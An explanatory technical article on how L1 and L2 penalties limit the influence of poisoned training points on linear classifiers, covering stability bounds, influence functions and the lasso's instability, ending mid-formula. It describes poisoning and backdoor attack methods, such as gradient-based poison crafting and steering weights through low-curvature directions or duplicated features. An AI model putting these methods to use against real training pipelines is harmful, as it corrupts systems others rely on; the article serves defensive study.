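# L1 and L2 regularisation under data poisoning: how each penalty limits the influence of malicious training points, and where the protection ends

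## Poisoned training data and penalties on the weights

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, by adding or changing examples, so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. L1 and L2 regularisation are standard training methods that penalise large weights, the learned numbers a model uses to turn inputs into predictions. Statisticians introduced these penalties to prevent overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidental patterns in its training data and does badly on new data. An overfitted model may also reproduce patterns that an attacker has planted, so the same penalties are a natural candidate for a defence.

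### Linear classifiers and their losses

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, such as a filter that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail using a weighted sum. The filter represents each message as a list of numbers x, one per feature (how often a certain word occurs, for instance), and computes a score f(x) = w·x + b. The term w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant offset. A positive score means spam (label +1), and a negative score means legitimate mail (label −1). The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line for two features and a flat surface for more. An attacker who poisons the training set is trying to move this boundary.

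Training sets w and b to make the average loss over the training examples small. The loss measures how badly a score fits its label, and its slope, the rate at which it changes with the score, determines how strongly one example influences the model. The squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², has slope f(x) − y, which grows without limit as the score moves away from the label. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), has slope −y while y·f(x) is below 1 and zero above that. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), has slope −y/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), whose size is always below 1.

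Suppose an attacker plants a message with the label −1 that the current weights score at +10. At that score, the slope of the squared loss is 11, that of the hinge loss is 1, and that of the logistic loss is just under 1. If the attacker makes the message extreme enough to score +100, the squared-loss slope rises to 101, while the other two stay at about 1. The message's pull on the weights is the slope times its feature vector x, divided by the number of examples n, so a bounded slope limits the pull only if the features are bounded too. At equal slope, a message that repeats a word a thousand times pulls on that word's weight a thousand times as hard as a message that contains it once.

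### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can do

An attacker can poison a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail just by sending email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, about once a week on all the mail its users receive. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker's messages contain tens of thousands of ordinary English words and enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. After retraining, the filter treats ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. With 101 such messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. SpamBayes scores words by its own statistical rule, without penalised weights, so the result shows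 how much damage poisoning can do but not whether L1 or L2 would limit it.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate attacks, such as the dictionary attack, aim to raise the model's overall error. Targeted attacks aim to change the model's answer on one or a few inputs and leave the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants a competitor's bid to land in the victim's spam folder. In their simulation, with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases. In a backdoor attack, the model gives a chosen output whenever the input contains a pattern called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. A poisoned street-sign classifier might read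 ordinary signs correctly but report a speed limit for any stop sign that carries a particular sticker.

The attacker's goal affects what a defence has to achieve. Ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals an indiscriminate attack, as NIST points out, because the damage is large and general. A targeted or backdoor attack barely changes overall accuracy. A penalty that keeps the average error low under poisoning could therefore still fail on the single input the attacker cares about.

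Any claim that a model resists poisoning also depends on the assumed attacker, and an analysis has to specify at least four things about that attacker. One is the poisoning fraction ε = k/n, where the attacker controls k of the n training points. Cinà and colleagues class fractions up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. The fraction can mislead because it counts examples and ignores their size. In the SpamBayes experiment, when the dictionary messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset.

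Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. A black-box attacker typically gathers similar data, trains a substitute model, designs the poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the real model. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, conceded that full knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, but assumed it because it yields a worst-case analysis. This assumption is sensible for judging a penalty, because a defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of it is fragile.

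An attacker's control over labels varies between applications. In the SpamBayes scenario, attackers could write any message body, but their mail always counted as spam. If a filter learns from its users' judgements, an attacker with an account can also choose labels. In malware detection, attackers often control only the files they submit to a shared threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus tools assign the labels. Researchers call an attack without control over labels "clean-label" and an attack that changes only labels "label flipping".

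Changing a few training labels can be enough to make a targeted error possible. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits the altered training set and also gives the attacker's answer on a chosen input. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, two changes were enough to let a particular "0" pass as a "4". They also proved that deciding whether the minimum lies below a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Their count covers every linear classifier that fits the altered labels, but an actual learner settles on one, so whether it makes the error depends on the loss and the penalty.

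The last assumption is the feasible domain, the range of feature values that poisoned points may take. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and confined the attacker to that box. In their malware-detection experiment, they did this by capping the count of each keyword in a PDF file at 20. They noted that an attacker could otherwise add unlimited keywords and "arbitrarily influence the training process". They used the squared loss, where both the slope and the feature values can grow, so the box limited the attacker's influence even before any penalty was applied.

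### The worst-case attack as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses data points and never touches the weights directly. The learner then trains on the clean and poisoned points together, and the attacker's success depends on the weights that come out. Write P for the poisoned points, Φ for the feasible domain, and ŵ(P) for the model that training produces. An indiscriminate attacker faces this problem:

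maximise, over P in Φ, the average loss of ŵ(P) on clean data,

where ŵ(P) minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λΩ(w) over the clean and poisoned points together.

In the second line, ℓ is the loss, Ω(w) is the penalty on the weights, and λ is the penalty strength, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the training loss. The attacker optimises the upper level and the learner the lower one, and their aims conflict. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that for a targeted attack the upper level becomes a minimisation, in which the attacker looks for points that make the loss small for the wrong answer on the target. Cinà and colleagues add a term that keeps the loss on other clean data low, so that the attack is hard to notice. They write the backdoor version in the same way, with inputs that carry the trigger as the targets.

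In practice, researchers solve the problem in repeated small steps. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) start with copies of genuine training points and flip their labels. They train the model, compute how the loss on clean data would change if each feature of each poisoned point moved slightly, and shift the points in the direction that raises the loss. They clip any value that leaves the feasible domain back to its edge, then train again. To compute the change in clean loss, they work out how far a small change in a poisoned point moves the weights that minimise the training objective, and how that movement affects the clean loss. The penalty enters this calculation because it alters how far the weights move.

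An exact solution is impractical for problems of realistic size, because the two-level problem is strongly NP-hard and the upper level generally has many separate peaks, even when the learner's own objective has a single minimum. The step-by-step search finds one of those peaks, possibly a low one. The damage measured in such an experiment is therefore a lower limit on what the attacker could have done, so good results for a penalty are weaker evidence than bad ones. A further complication is that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the learner re-choose λ under attack, while most earlier work held it fixed.

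### The penalties

The L2 penalty is Ω(w) = ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is Ω(w) = ‖w‖₁, the sum of their absolute values. In regression, the L2 penalty is called ridge and the L1 penalty is called the lasso. The elastic net combines them as Ω(w) = ρ‖w‖₁ + (1 − ρ)·½‖w‖², with ρ between 0 and 1. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) gave fast algorithms for all three, for both linear and logistic regression. Minimising the loss plus λΩ(w) gives the same solution as minimising the loss alone while keeping Ω(w) below some limit, and a larger λ corresponds to a tighter limit. The offset b does not appear in Ω, so shifting the boundary by changing b does not change the penalty.

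A model with a single feature shows how differently the two penalties act. Suppose the feature is standardised to mean 0 and mean square 1, and the learner uses the squared loss. Let w be the feature's weight, and let a be the average product of the feature and the label, which measures how well the feature predicts the label. Up to a constant, the average loss is then ½w² − aw, and without a penalty the best weight is a.

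With the L2 penalty, the learner minimises ½w² − aw + ½λw². Setting the slope to zero gives w = a/(1 + λ), so every weight shrinks by the same proportion. The L1 penalty replaces ½λw² with λ|w|, whose slope is λ for any positive weight, however small. If a is larger than λ, the minimum is at w = a − λ, and if a is less than −λ, it is at w = a + λ. If a lies between −λ and λ, the weight is exactly zero, because moving it away from zero would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015) call this operation soft thresholding in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*. The L2 penalty does not produce these zeros, because its slope, λw, shrinks to zero as the weight does.

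At λ = 0.1, a strong feature and a weak one come out as follows (the elastic net here has ρ = ½):

| Average product a | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.429 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |

The lasso shrinks the strong feature's weight more than ridge does and sets the weak feature's weight to zero. It selects the features whose weights are not zero, and this built-in selection is a large part of its appeal when there are thousands of candidates.

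A small demonstration by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggests that shrinkage might also blunt an attack. They drew 16 points for each of two classes and trained a logistic classifier, then planted one mislabelled point where it would do the most harm. Without a penalty the decision boundary moved a long way. With an L2 penalty it shifted only slightly. (They write the penalty strength as an exponent; their setting puts a factor of 20 on ½‖w‖².)

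Small weights alone do not explain the protection, because halving w and b together keeps the sign of every score and leaves the boundary unchanged. The attacker's influence depends on how far they can move the weights relative to their size, and by that measure the penalties protect less in the one-feature example than the smaller weights suggest. Suppose an attacker flips the labels of a tenth of the training points, each with a product of feature and label equal to 1. The average product a falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The unpenalised weight drops by 40%, and so does the ridge weight, from 0.455 to 0.273, while the lasso weight drops by half, from 0.4 to 0.2. On the weak feature, the lasso does better against small attacks. Flips that raise a from 0.05 to 0.09 increase the ridge weight but leave the lasso weight at zero. Flips that raise a to 0.15 make the lasso weight nonzero too.

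Both penalties make the weights smaller. Does that make them harder for an attacker to move?

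## How an L2 penalty limits the pull of a few points

An L2 penalty makes the weights harder to move, and for the hinge and logistic losses a short calculation gives an upper limit on how far a given number of poisoned points can move them. The limit comes from the shape of the training objective, which can be pictured as a surface above the space of possible weights, with the trained model at its lowest point. Each training example tilts the surface slightly. A small tilt moves the lowest point a long way if the surface is nearly flat, but hardly at all if it is a steep bowl. The penalty ½λ‖w‖² is bowl-shaped, so adding it to the loss guarantees some steepness in every direction, whatever the data.

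The technical name for this guaranteed steepness is strong convexity. Write ∇J(w) for the gradient of the objective J, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. J is λ-strongly convex if, for any two weight vectors u and v,

(∇J(u) − ∇J(v))·(u − v) ≥ λ‖u − v‖².

In other words, the slope along the line from v to u rises by at least λ for every unit of distance. The hinge, logistic and squared losses are convex (they never curve downwards), so they can add to the penalty's curvature but cannot cancel it. The L1 penalty has a constant slope on either side of zero, so it adds no curvature there. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that the lasso has no useful guarantee of this kind.

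### Deriving the limit

The derivation assumes that the slope of the loss never exceeds some number L in absolute value, and that no feature vector, clean or poisoned, is longer than R. L is 1 for the hinge and logistic losses, but the squared loss has no such limit. The second assumption is a condition on the feasible domain. The derivation leaves out the offset b for now.

Let w be the weights trained on n clean points, and let w′ be the weights trained after an attacker replaces k of those points. Each minimises its own objective, so the clean objective has zero gradient at w and the poisoned objective has zero gradient at w′.

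The clean and poisoned objectives share the penalty and n − k of the points, so their gradients at w′ differ only through the k replaced points. Each point contributes its loss slope times its feature vector, divided by n, which has length at most LR/n. Replacing a point removes one contribution and adds another, so it changes the gradient by at most 2LR/n, and k replacements change it by at most 2kLR/n. The poisoned gradient at w′ is zero, so the clean gradient there has length at most 2kLR/n.

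Strong convexity turns this into a distance. Because the clean gradient is zero at w and its slope rises by at least λ per unit of distance, its length at w′ is at least λ‖w − w′‖. Putting the two facts together gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2kLR/(λn).

An input's score is the dot product of the weights and a feature vector of length at most R, so the attacker can change it by at most 2kLR²/(λn). If the input's clean score is further from zero than that, the attacker cannot flip its predicted label.

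A defender who suspects poisoning can use the bound without knowing the clean scores, because it limits how far the poisoned and clean scores can differ. If the poisoned model's score for an input is further from zero than 2kLR²/(λn), the clean model would have given the same label. The defender needs only an upper limit on k. The formula also covers an attacker who adds points instead of replacing them, provided that n counts the whole poisoned training set.

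The result is older than most work on poisoning. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, called a learning algorithm uniformly stable, with constant β, if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. For L2-penalised learning they proved that β is at most L²R²/(λn). (They write the penalty without the factor ½, so their λ is half the one used here.) They wanted to predict how well a model would do on new data. Their predictions assume that the training points are random draws, so they fail when points are poisoned. The stability bound still holds, because it applies to every training set, including one designed by an attacker.

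Bousquet and Elisseeff also explained why the bound applies to scores, not errors. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 when a score crosses zero, so it has no useful stability constant. A very stable classifier can still change its answer on an input near the boundary.

Privacy researchers also use this inequality, because hiding one person's record, like resisting one malicious record, depends on how far a single record can move the model. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) wanted to publish a trained classifier without revealing any one person's record. They proved that changing one record moves the weights by at most 2/(λn) when L and R are both 1, and they used this bound to decide how much random noise to add to the weights before publication.

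### What the limit is worth in numbers

Suppose there are 5,000 training points, λ = 0.01, and L = R = 1, so λn = 50. Replacing one point can then move the weights, and therefore any score, by at most 0.04. The limit rises to 2 for 50 points (1% of the set) and 10 for 250 points (5%). An input with a score of 1 is safe against up to 24 poisoned points, or about 0.5% of the data.

Whether a movement of 2 or 10 is large depends on the length of the weight vector. With the logistic loss, a model with all weights at zero has an average loss of log 2, about 0.693. Training never ends at weights whose penalty alone exceeds that, because the zero model would be better. So ½λ‖w‖² is at most 0.693, and with λ = 0.01 the weight vector cannot be longer than about 11.8. Bousquet and Elisseeff used the same argument to bound the solution for losses in general. At 5% poisoning, the guarantee permits a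 movement of 10, which is close to this limit on the vector's length.

The comparison is even less favourable because 11.8 is a loose ceiling on ‖w‖. Setting the gradient to zero shows that λ‖w‖² equals the average of m/(1 + eᵐ) over the training points, where m = y·f(x). That expression never exceeds 0.279, so the true ceiling is about 5.3. With R = 1, no score can exceed 5.3 either. Once 132 points (2.6% of the data) are poisoned, the bound therefore cannot certify any prediction of a logistic classifier with this penalty.

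The assumption R = 1 is also optimistic. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and let the attacker set every pixel to any value between 0 and 1. An all-white image then has length 28, so R² is 784. At λ = 0.01, the bound on how much one poisoned image can change a score is 31. Dividing every pixel by 28 restores R = 1, but the weights then have to be 28 times larger to produce the same scores. The penalty therefore counts 784 times as much, which is equivalent to multiplying λ by 784.

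These figures are worst-case limits, and an actual attack will often have a smaller effect. The loss on real data usually adds curvature, which the bound ignores. The bound also assumes that all k poisoned points pull in the same direction. Scattered errors would partly cancel, but an attacker can avoid this by planting identical copies of one point.

### What a larger penalty cannot do

Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 cuts the limit for 250 points from 10 to 0.1, but it also shortens the weight vector. The effect on the boundary depends on how far the attacker moves the vector relative to its length, so a lower limit alone doesn't guarantee a more stable boundary.

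At the minimum, the pull of the penalty, λw, balances the average pull of the training points. That average has length at most LR, so ‖w‖ ≤ LR/λ. An attacker who controls a fraction ε = k/n of the points can move the weights by at most 2εLR/λ. Both limits are proportional to 1/λ, so their ratio is 2ε whatever the value of λ. With 5% of the data, an attacker can move the weights by up to a tenth of their greatest possible length, whether λ is 1 or 100. On real data, the pulls of the clean points partly cancel, so the clean weight vector is shorter than LR/λ and the attacker's relative movement can be much larger than 2ε.

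The hinge loss shows exactly what happens at large λ. Once λ exceeds R², every score is smaller than 1, so every training point lies in the region where the slope of the hinge loss is −y. The solution is then

w = (1/(λn)) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

When the two classes are the same size, this vector points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class. The classifier now compares class means, and λ affects only the length of w. As λ grows, the solution under logistic loss approaches this same solution multiplied by ½.

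An attacker can reverse this direction. Suppose the two class means are 0.1 apart, so that the average of yᵢxᵢ has length 0.05. The attacker replaces a typical 5% of the points with points of length 1 that pull the opposite way. The new average is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.0025. The weight vector now points backwards, so the classifier gives every input the opposite label, whether λ is 2 or 2,000. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly remarked, in the context of privacy, that regularisation limits the size of the change in the weights but does not account for how sensitive their direction is to the data.

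On a less vulnerable dataset, where every clean point has length 1 and pulls in the same direction, the same attack shortens w by exactly 2ε of its length, or 10%. This is the most the bound allows, so the bound can't be tightened without assuming more about the data.

A larger penalty still removes one of the attacker's advantages. With a weak penalty, a logistic classifier gives the clean points high scores on the correct side, where the loss is nearly flat. A clean point with y·f(x) = 3 has a slope of 0.047, while a mislabelled point with y·f(x) = −3 has a slope of 0.953, about 20 times as large. At those scores, and with equally long feature vectors, poisoned points that make up 5% of the data pull slightly harder than the other 95%. As λ grows, all scores shrink towards zero and all slopes approach ½, so the pull of each poisoned point approaches that of a clean point with an equally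 long feature vector.

This effect probably explains why one planted point among 32 clean ones did so little against the L2 penalty in the demonstration by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. Their penalty is strong enough that a classifier with moderate feature values comes close to comparing class means. One point in 33 then has about 3% of the total influence, unless it lies much further out than the rest. In their larger experiments, they found that a very large fixed penalty kept the damage from poisoning moderate but gave a poorer fit, with higher error on clean data, especially for photographs of aeroplanes and frogs.

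### The unpenalised offset

The derivation left out the offset b. Because the penalty does not include b, the objective has no guaranteed curvature in b, and the bound does not cover it. Bousquet and Elisseeff analysed support vector machines without an offset for this reason, and left open whether their analysis could include one.

A strong penalty can make the offset b the model's most vulnerable part. Suppose a logistic classifier has λ = 10, R = 1 and equally many examples of each class. An attacker relabels 5% of the training points from negative to positive, which makes the split 55 to 45. Because the penalty holds the weights near zero, the classifier can fit the new proportions only through b, which rises to about log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. The weights can contribute at most about 0.05 to any score, so every score is positive and the classifier labels every input positive. This happens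 even though the weights have moved very little, as the bound guarantees.

The simplest fix is to treat b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and to penalise it with the other weights. The bound then applies to the whole model, with R² + 1 in place of R². For R = 1, this doubles the limit on the change in a score. Penalising the offset b also pulls it towards zero, which lowers accuracy if the best boundary lies far from the origin.

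### Which directions the penalty protects

The bound is the same in every direction because it counts only the curvature from the penalty. Clean data add curvature in the directions where they vary. If many training emails contain a certain word, changing that word's weight alters many scores and raises the loss on many examples, so the clean data limit how far poisoned points can move it. They do little to limit the weight of a word that almost no email contains. An attacker gets the most movement per poisoned point in directions where the clean data hardly vary, and the L2 penalty helps most in those directions.

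An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, gives the rate at which the model's weights move when one training point gains a little extra weight in the average loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the tool to modern machine-learning models. The influence of a point on the weights is −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss at that point and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. The Hessian's eigenvectors are the axes of the bowl formed by the objective, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one axis.

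An L2 penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue and leaves the axes unchanged. If the clean data supply curvature c along some axis, and a new point has a gradient component g along it, then adding the point to a large training set of size n moves the weights along that axis by about

g/(n(c + λ)).

Without the penalty, the movement would be g/(nc), so the penalty multiplies it by c/(c + λ). This factor is close to 1 when c is much larger than λ and close to 0 when c is much smaller.

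Consider a model with two axes. The clean data vary a good deal along the first, with curvature 0.1, and very little along the second, with curvature 0.001. With n = 5,000, a poisoned point whose gradient has length 1 and lies entirely along one axis moves the weights by the following amounts:

| Penalty strength λ | Movement along the first axis (c = 0.1) | Movement along the second axis (c = 0.001) |
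|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty reduces the movement along the first axis by 9% and along the second by 91%. The movement at this λ cannot exceed 1/(nλ) = 0.02, however small c is. The general bound is twice as large, 0.04, because it covers replacing a point, which also removes a clean one.

The example also shows how L2 can protect the boundary as well as shorten the weights. Suppose that without a penalty the clean weight vector has length 2 and lies along the first axis. Ten poisoned points add a component of approximately 2 along the second axis, which tilts the boundary by 45 degrees. At λ = 0.01 the clean component shrinks to 1.82 and the poisoned one to 0.18, so the tilt is about 6 degrees. At λ = 0.1 it is about 1 degree. L2 cannot reduce the tilt this way in a model with one feature, because the clean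 weight and the poisoned change lie along the same axis and shrink by the same factor. Ridge therefore gave no relative protection in the earlier one-feature example.

A few points can have a strong effect in a direction with little data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of them, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. With four children among 20,000 patients, the data contribute a curvature of at most 0.00005 along the weight of the feature that marks a child. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.01 would contribute 200 times as much. It would have limited the influence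 of those four records, but suppressed a real difference between children and adults just as strongly.

The formula assumes tiny changes, but it works well for the removal of single points. Koh and Liang trained a logistic classifier on 55,000 digit images with an L2 penalty of 0.01, then removed influential images one at a time and retrained. The actual changes in the loss on a test image closely matched the predicted ones. They also tested a small neural network that had not finished training. Its curvature was negative in some directions, so they added 0.01 to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix before applying the formula, which amounts to adding an L2 penalty. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Neither test covers an attacker who controls 5% of the data. That many coordinated points can move the weights to a region where the slopes and curvature are different,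 and only the general bound still holds there.

Theory also limits the influence of the worst possible point when the share of poisoned data is very small. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which the influence function of a regularised kernel classifier exists and is bounded. A kernel classifier is linear in a transformed set of features, and the paper's cases include kernel logistic regression and support vector machines. The formula above shows why a bound is possible. If the gradient is never longer than LR and every eigenvalue is at least λ, the influence cannot exceed LR/λ, wherever the attacker puts the point. Some kernels also limit R. The widely used Gaussian kernel gives every transformed input length 1, so an attacker gains no extra influence by making the raw feature values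 enormous.

The eigenvalue account suggests that a moderate L2 penalty should hinder some targeted attacks more than indiscriminate ones. An indiscriminate attacker wants to change the scores of many ordinary inputs, which vary mostly along the high-curvature axes, where the penalty removes little of the attacker's influence. A targeted attacker can use a low-curvature axis, where the penalty removes more. Even a large planted weight along such an axis barely affects ordinary inputs, but it can decide the label of an unusual input that has a large component there.

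An attack by Koh and Liang fits the first half of that account. They took an image-recognition network, froze all but its last layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 images. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they looked for an imperceptible change to a single training image that would flip the answer. Changing one training image worked for 57% of the test images, changing two worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one. The changes pushed the training images in directions of low variance. The images moved by less than 1% of their typical distance from the class average when measured in pixels, but by about the full distance when measured in the features that the last layer used.

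If those feature vectors had length at most 1 and λ had been 0.01, one altered image among 1,800 could not have changed any score by more than 0.11. So many flips imply a weaker penalty, longer feature vectors or many scores close to zero. The experiment did not vary the penalty, so it shows where a targeted attack pushes but not how much a larger λ would have reduced its success.

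## Why an L1 penalty gives no such guarantee

An L1 penalty cancels a poisoned point's small influences on features that the model leaves out, but it does not limit the point's influence on the weights of features that the model uses.

### A threshold for unused features

The pull on feature j is the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢⱼ over the training points, which is the rate at which the average squared loss would fall if that feature's weight rose. At the lasso's solution, the pull on any feature with a nonzero weight has size exactly λ, because it cancels the slope of the penalty. If the weight is zero, the pull can have any size up to λ, so an attacker has to push it past λ to bring the feature into the model.

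For example, a spam filter might be trained on 5,000 messages with λ = 0.01 and have a feature that equals 1 when a message contains a certain word. The word occurs in 50 messages, 35 spam and 15 legitimate. If those messages contain nothing else that the filter uses, the pull on the word is (35 − 15)/5,000 = 0.004. This is below λ, so the lasso gives the word a weight of zero. The attacker then replaces messages that lack the word with messages labelled spam that contain only this word. Each replacement raises the pull by 0.0002.

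| Poisoned messages | Pull on the word | Lasso weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The first 30 messages have no effect on the lasso weight, while the ridge weight starts to rise with the first message. The next 30 move the lasso weight by 0.27 and the ridge weight by 0.12.

The threshold gives little protection to a feature whose pull is already just below λ, and a capable attacker will look for such features. Poisoned points can also act indirectly by shifting the weights of features in use. This changes the model's errors on the clean messages, which in turn changes the pull on every unused feature.

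### No added curvature for selected features

To improve a poisoned point step by step, an attacker needs to know how the trained weights respond when the point moves slightly. Xiao and colleagues worked this out by requiring the balance condition to hold both before and after the move. Without the offset b, their result is

(Σ + λV)Δw = −(1/n)MΔx.

Here Δx is the shift in the poisoned point and Δw is the resulting change in the weights. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training points and gives the curvature of the squared loss. M depends on the poisoned point's features, its current error and the weights. The penalty's curvature appears only in the term λV, which is zero for the lasso, λ times the identity matrix for ridge, and (1 − ρ)λ times the identity for the elastic net.

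In a direction where the data supply curvature c, the response is therefore proportional to 1/c for the lasso, 1/(c + λ) for ridge and 1/(c + (1 − ρ)λ) for the elastic net. In the previous section's example, one poisoned point moved the ridge weights by 0.018 along the low-curvature axis at λ = 0.01. If all the features along that axis have nonzero weights, the same point moves the lasso weights by 0.2, the same as with no penalty. It moves the elastic net weights by 0.033 when ρ = ½. The lasso still helps indirectly, because leaving features out removes some of the low-curvature directions that an attacker could use.

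The L1 penalty's sharp corner at zero does not make the attack harder to compute. At a zero weight, the slope of the penalty can take any value between −λ and λ, but Xiao and colleagues pointed out that the balance condition fixes this value at the solution, so the attacker has only one direction to follow.

### Two features that carry the same information

The missing curvature matters most when two features are interchangeable. Suppose two words, perhaps the two halves of a company's name, always occur together in the clean messages. The clean data then determine only the sum of their weights, say 0.8. The attacker adds one message that contains the first word without the second.

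Under an L2 penalty, the cheapest way to split 0.8 is 0.4 and 0.4. The balance conditions for the two weights are identical except for the attacker's message. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap between the weights of

gδ/(λn),

where g is the size of the loss slope at the attacker's message and δ is the difference between its two feature values. For n = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and g = δ = 1, the gap is 0.1. If the message carries the spam label, the weights become 0.45 and 0.35. If it carries the legitimate label, they become 0.35 and 0.45.

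The splits (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) all have the same L1 penalty and fit the clean data equally well. Only the loss on the attacker's message differs between them, so that message determines which split training selects. Labelling it spam puts the whole 0.8 on the first word, and labelling it legitimate puts the whole 0.8 on the second. The weights shift no further because making one of them negative would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss.

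A later message that contains only the first word then scores 0.8 or 0 under the lasso, depending on the label of one of the thousand training messages. Under ridge it scores 0.45 or 0.35. Adding clean data of the same kind to reach a million messages shrinks the ridge gap to 0.0001, but one message can still move all of the lasso's weight.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Xu and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem about uniform stability. For ridge regression with bounded data, the stability constant β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To show how badly the lasso does by comparison, they defined a "trivial bound", the largest error the lasso can make on any allowed input with a true label of 0 after training on any allowed data. This bound doesn't shrink as n grows, because a training set can repeat the worst examples any number of times.

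The theorem applies when the allowed data include cases where every feature has an exact copy. The lasso's β is then at least as large as the trivial bound for the same problem without the copies, so no useful guarantee of uniform stability is possible.

The proof starts from the training set and the input z that produce the largest error. Let w be the lasso's weights on that training set. After every feature is copied, the weights (w, 0), which use only the first copies, and (0, w), which use only the second, are both solutions. We then add one training point with the label 0, in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies equal z. The weights (w, 0) give this point a score of 0, which matches its label, so they remain a solution. Without the point, (0, w) is also a solution, but it gives the point a score of w·z, and the resulting error equals the trivial bound.

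The argument depends on ties, since it lets the lasso choose (w, 0) with the extra point and (0, w) without it. Software with a fixed tie-breaking rule might not switch, but an attacker can work around the rule. If the rule always puts the weight on the first copies, the attacker puts z in those copies instead and forces the weight onto the second. If the rule splits the weight evenly, the extra point still changes the error by half the trivial bound, however large n is. The construction needs a feasible domain in which the copies can differ. If the defender computes one feature from the other, such as a length in feet from the same length in metres, the attacker cannot make them differ.

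*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the conclusion from the lasso to sparse learning in general. It proves that no algorithm can be both sparse and stable, which the paper presents as a no-free-lunch theorem. However, "sparse" here does not cover every learner that sets some weights to zero. The lasso proof relies on a learner that can drop one of two identical features without increasing its objective, so it does not apply to one that always shares weight between identical features.

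### When the lasso is stable

Exact copies are the worst case. If each of the two words instead appears without the other in five of the 1,000 clean messages, those ten messages give the squared loss some curvature along the direction that shifts weight from one word to the other. A poisoned message with a loss slope of 1 then changes the gap between the lasso weights by about 0.2 and the gap between the ridge weights by about 0.07. The lasso is still about three times as sensitive, but a single message no longer moves all the weight.

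Smith and Thakurta (2013), in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, gave conditions under which the lasso's selected features stay the same when anyone adds or removes any k training points. They assumed that the clean labels come from a linear model with s relevant features plus noise, and that every feature value, clean or poisoned, lies between −1 and 1. Labels cannot exceed s in size. The clean data must also meet four conditions:

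- Every relevant feature has a true weight well away from zero.
- The relevant features predict each irrelevant feature only weakly. In a least-squares prediction of an irrelevant feature, the coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true weight, must sum to less than ¼ in size. An exact copy of a relevant feature has a coefficient of 1, so it fails.
- The data supply curvature of at least Ψ in every direction among the relevant features.
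- The noise has little correlation with the irrelevant features.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns stability across every possible training set, so it does not rule out stability on such data. Smith and Thakurta also showed that independent, normally distributed features satisfy the conditions with high probability once n is large enough.

The number of points that their theorem tolerates is small. With p features, noise of size σ and λ = 4σ√(log p / n), it requires

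k ≤ σ√(n log p) / (2s²(1 + 1/Ψ)).

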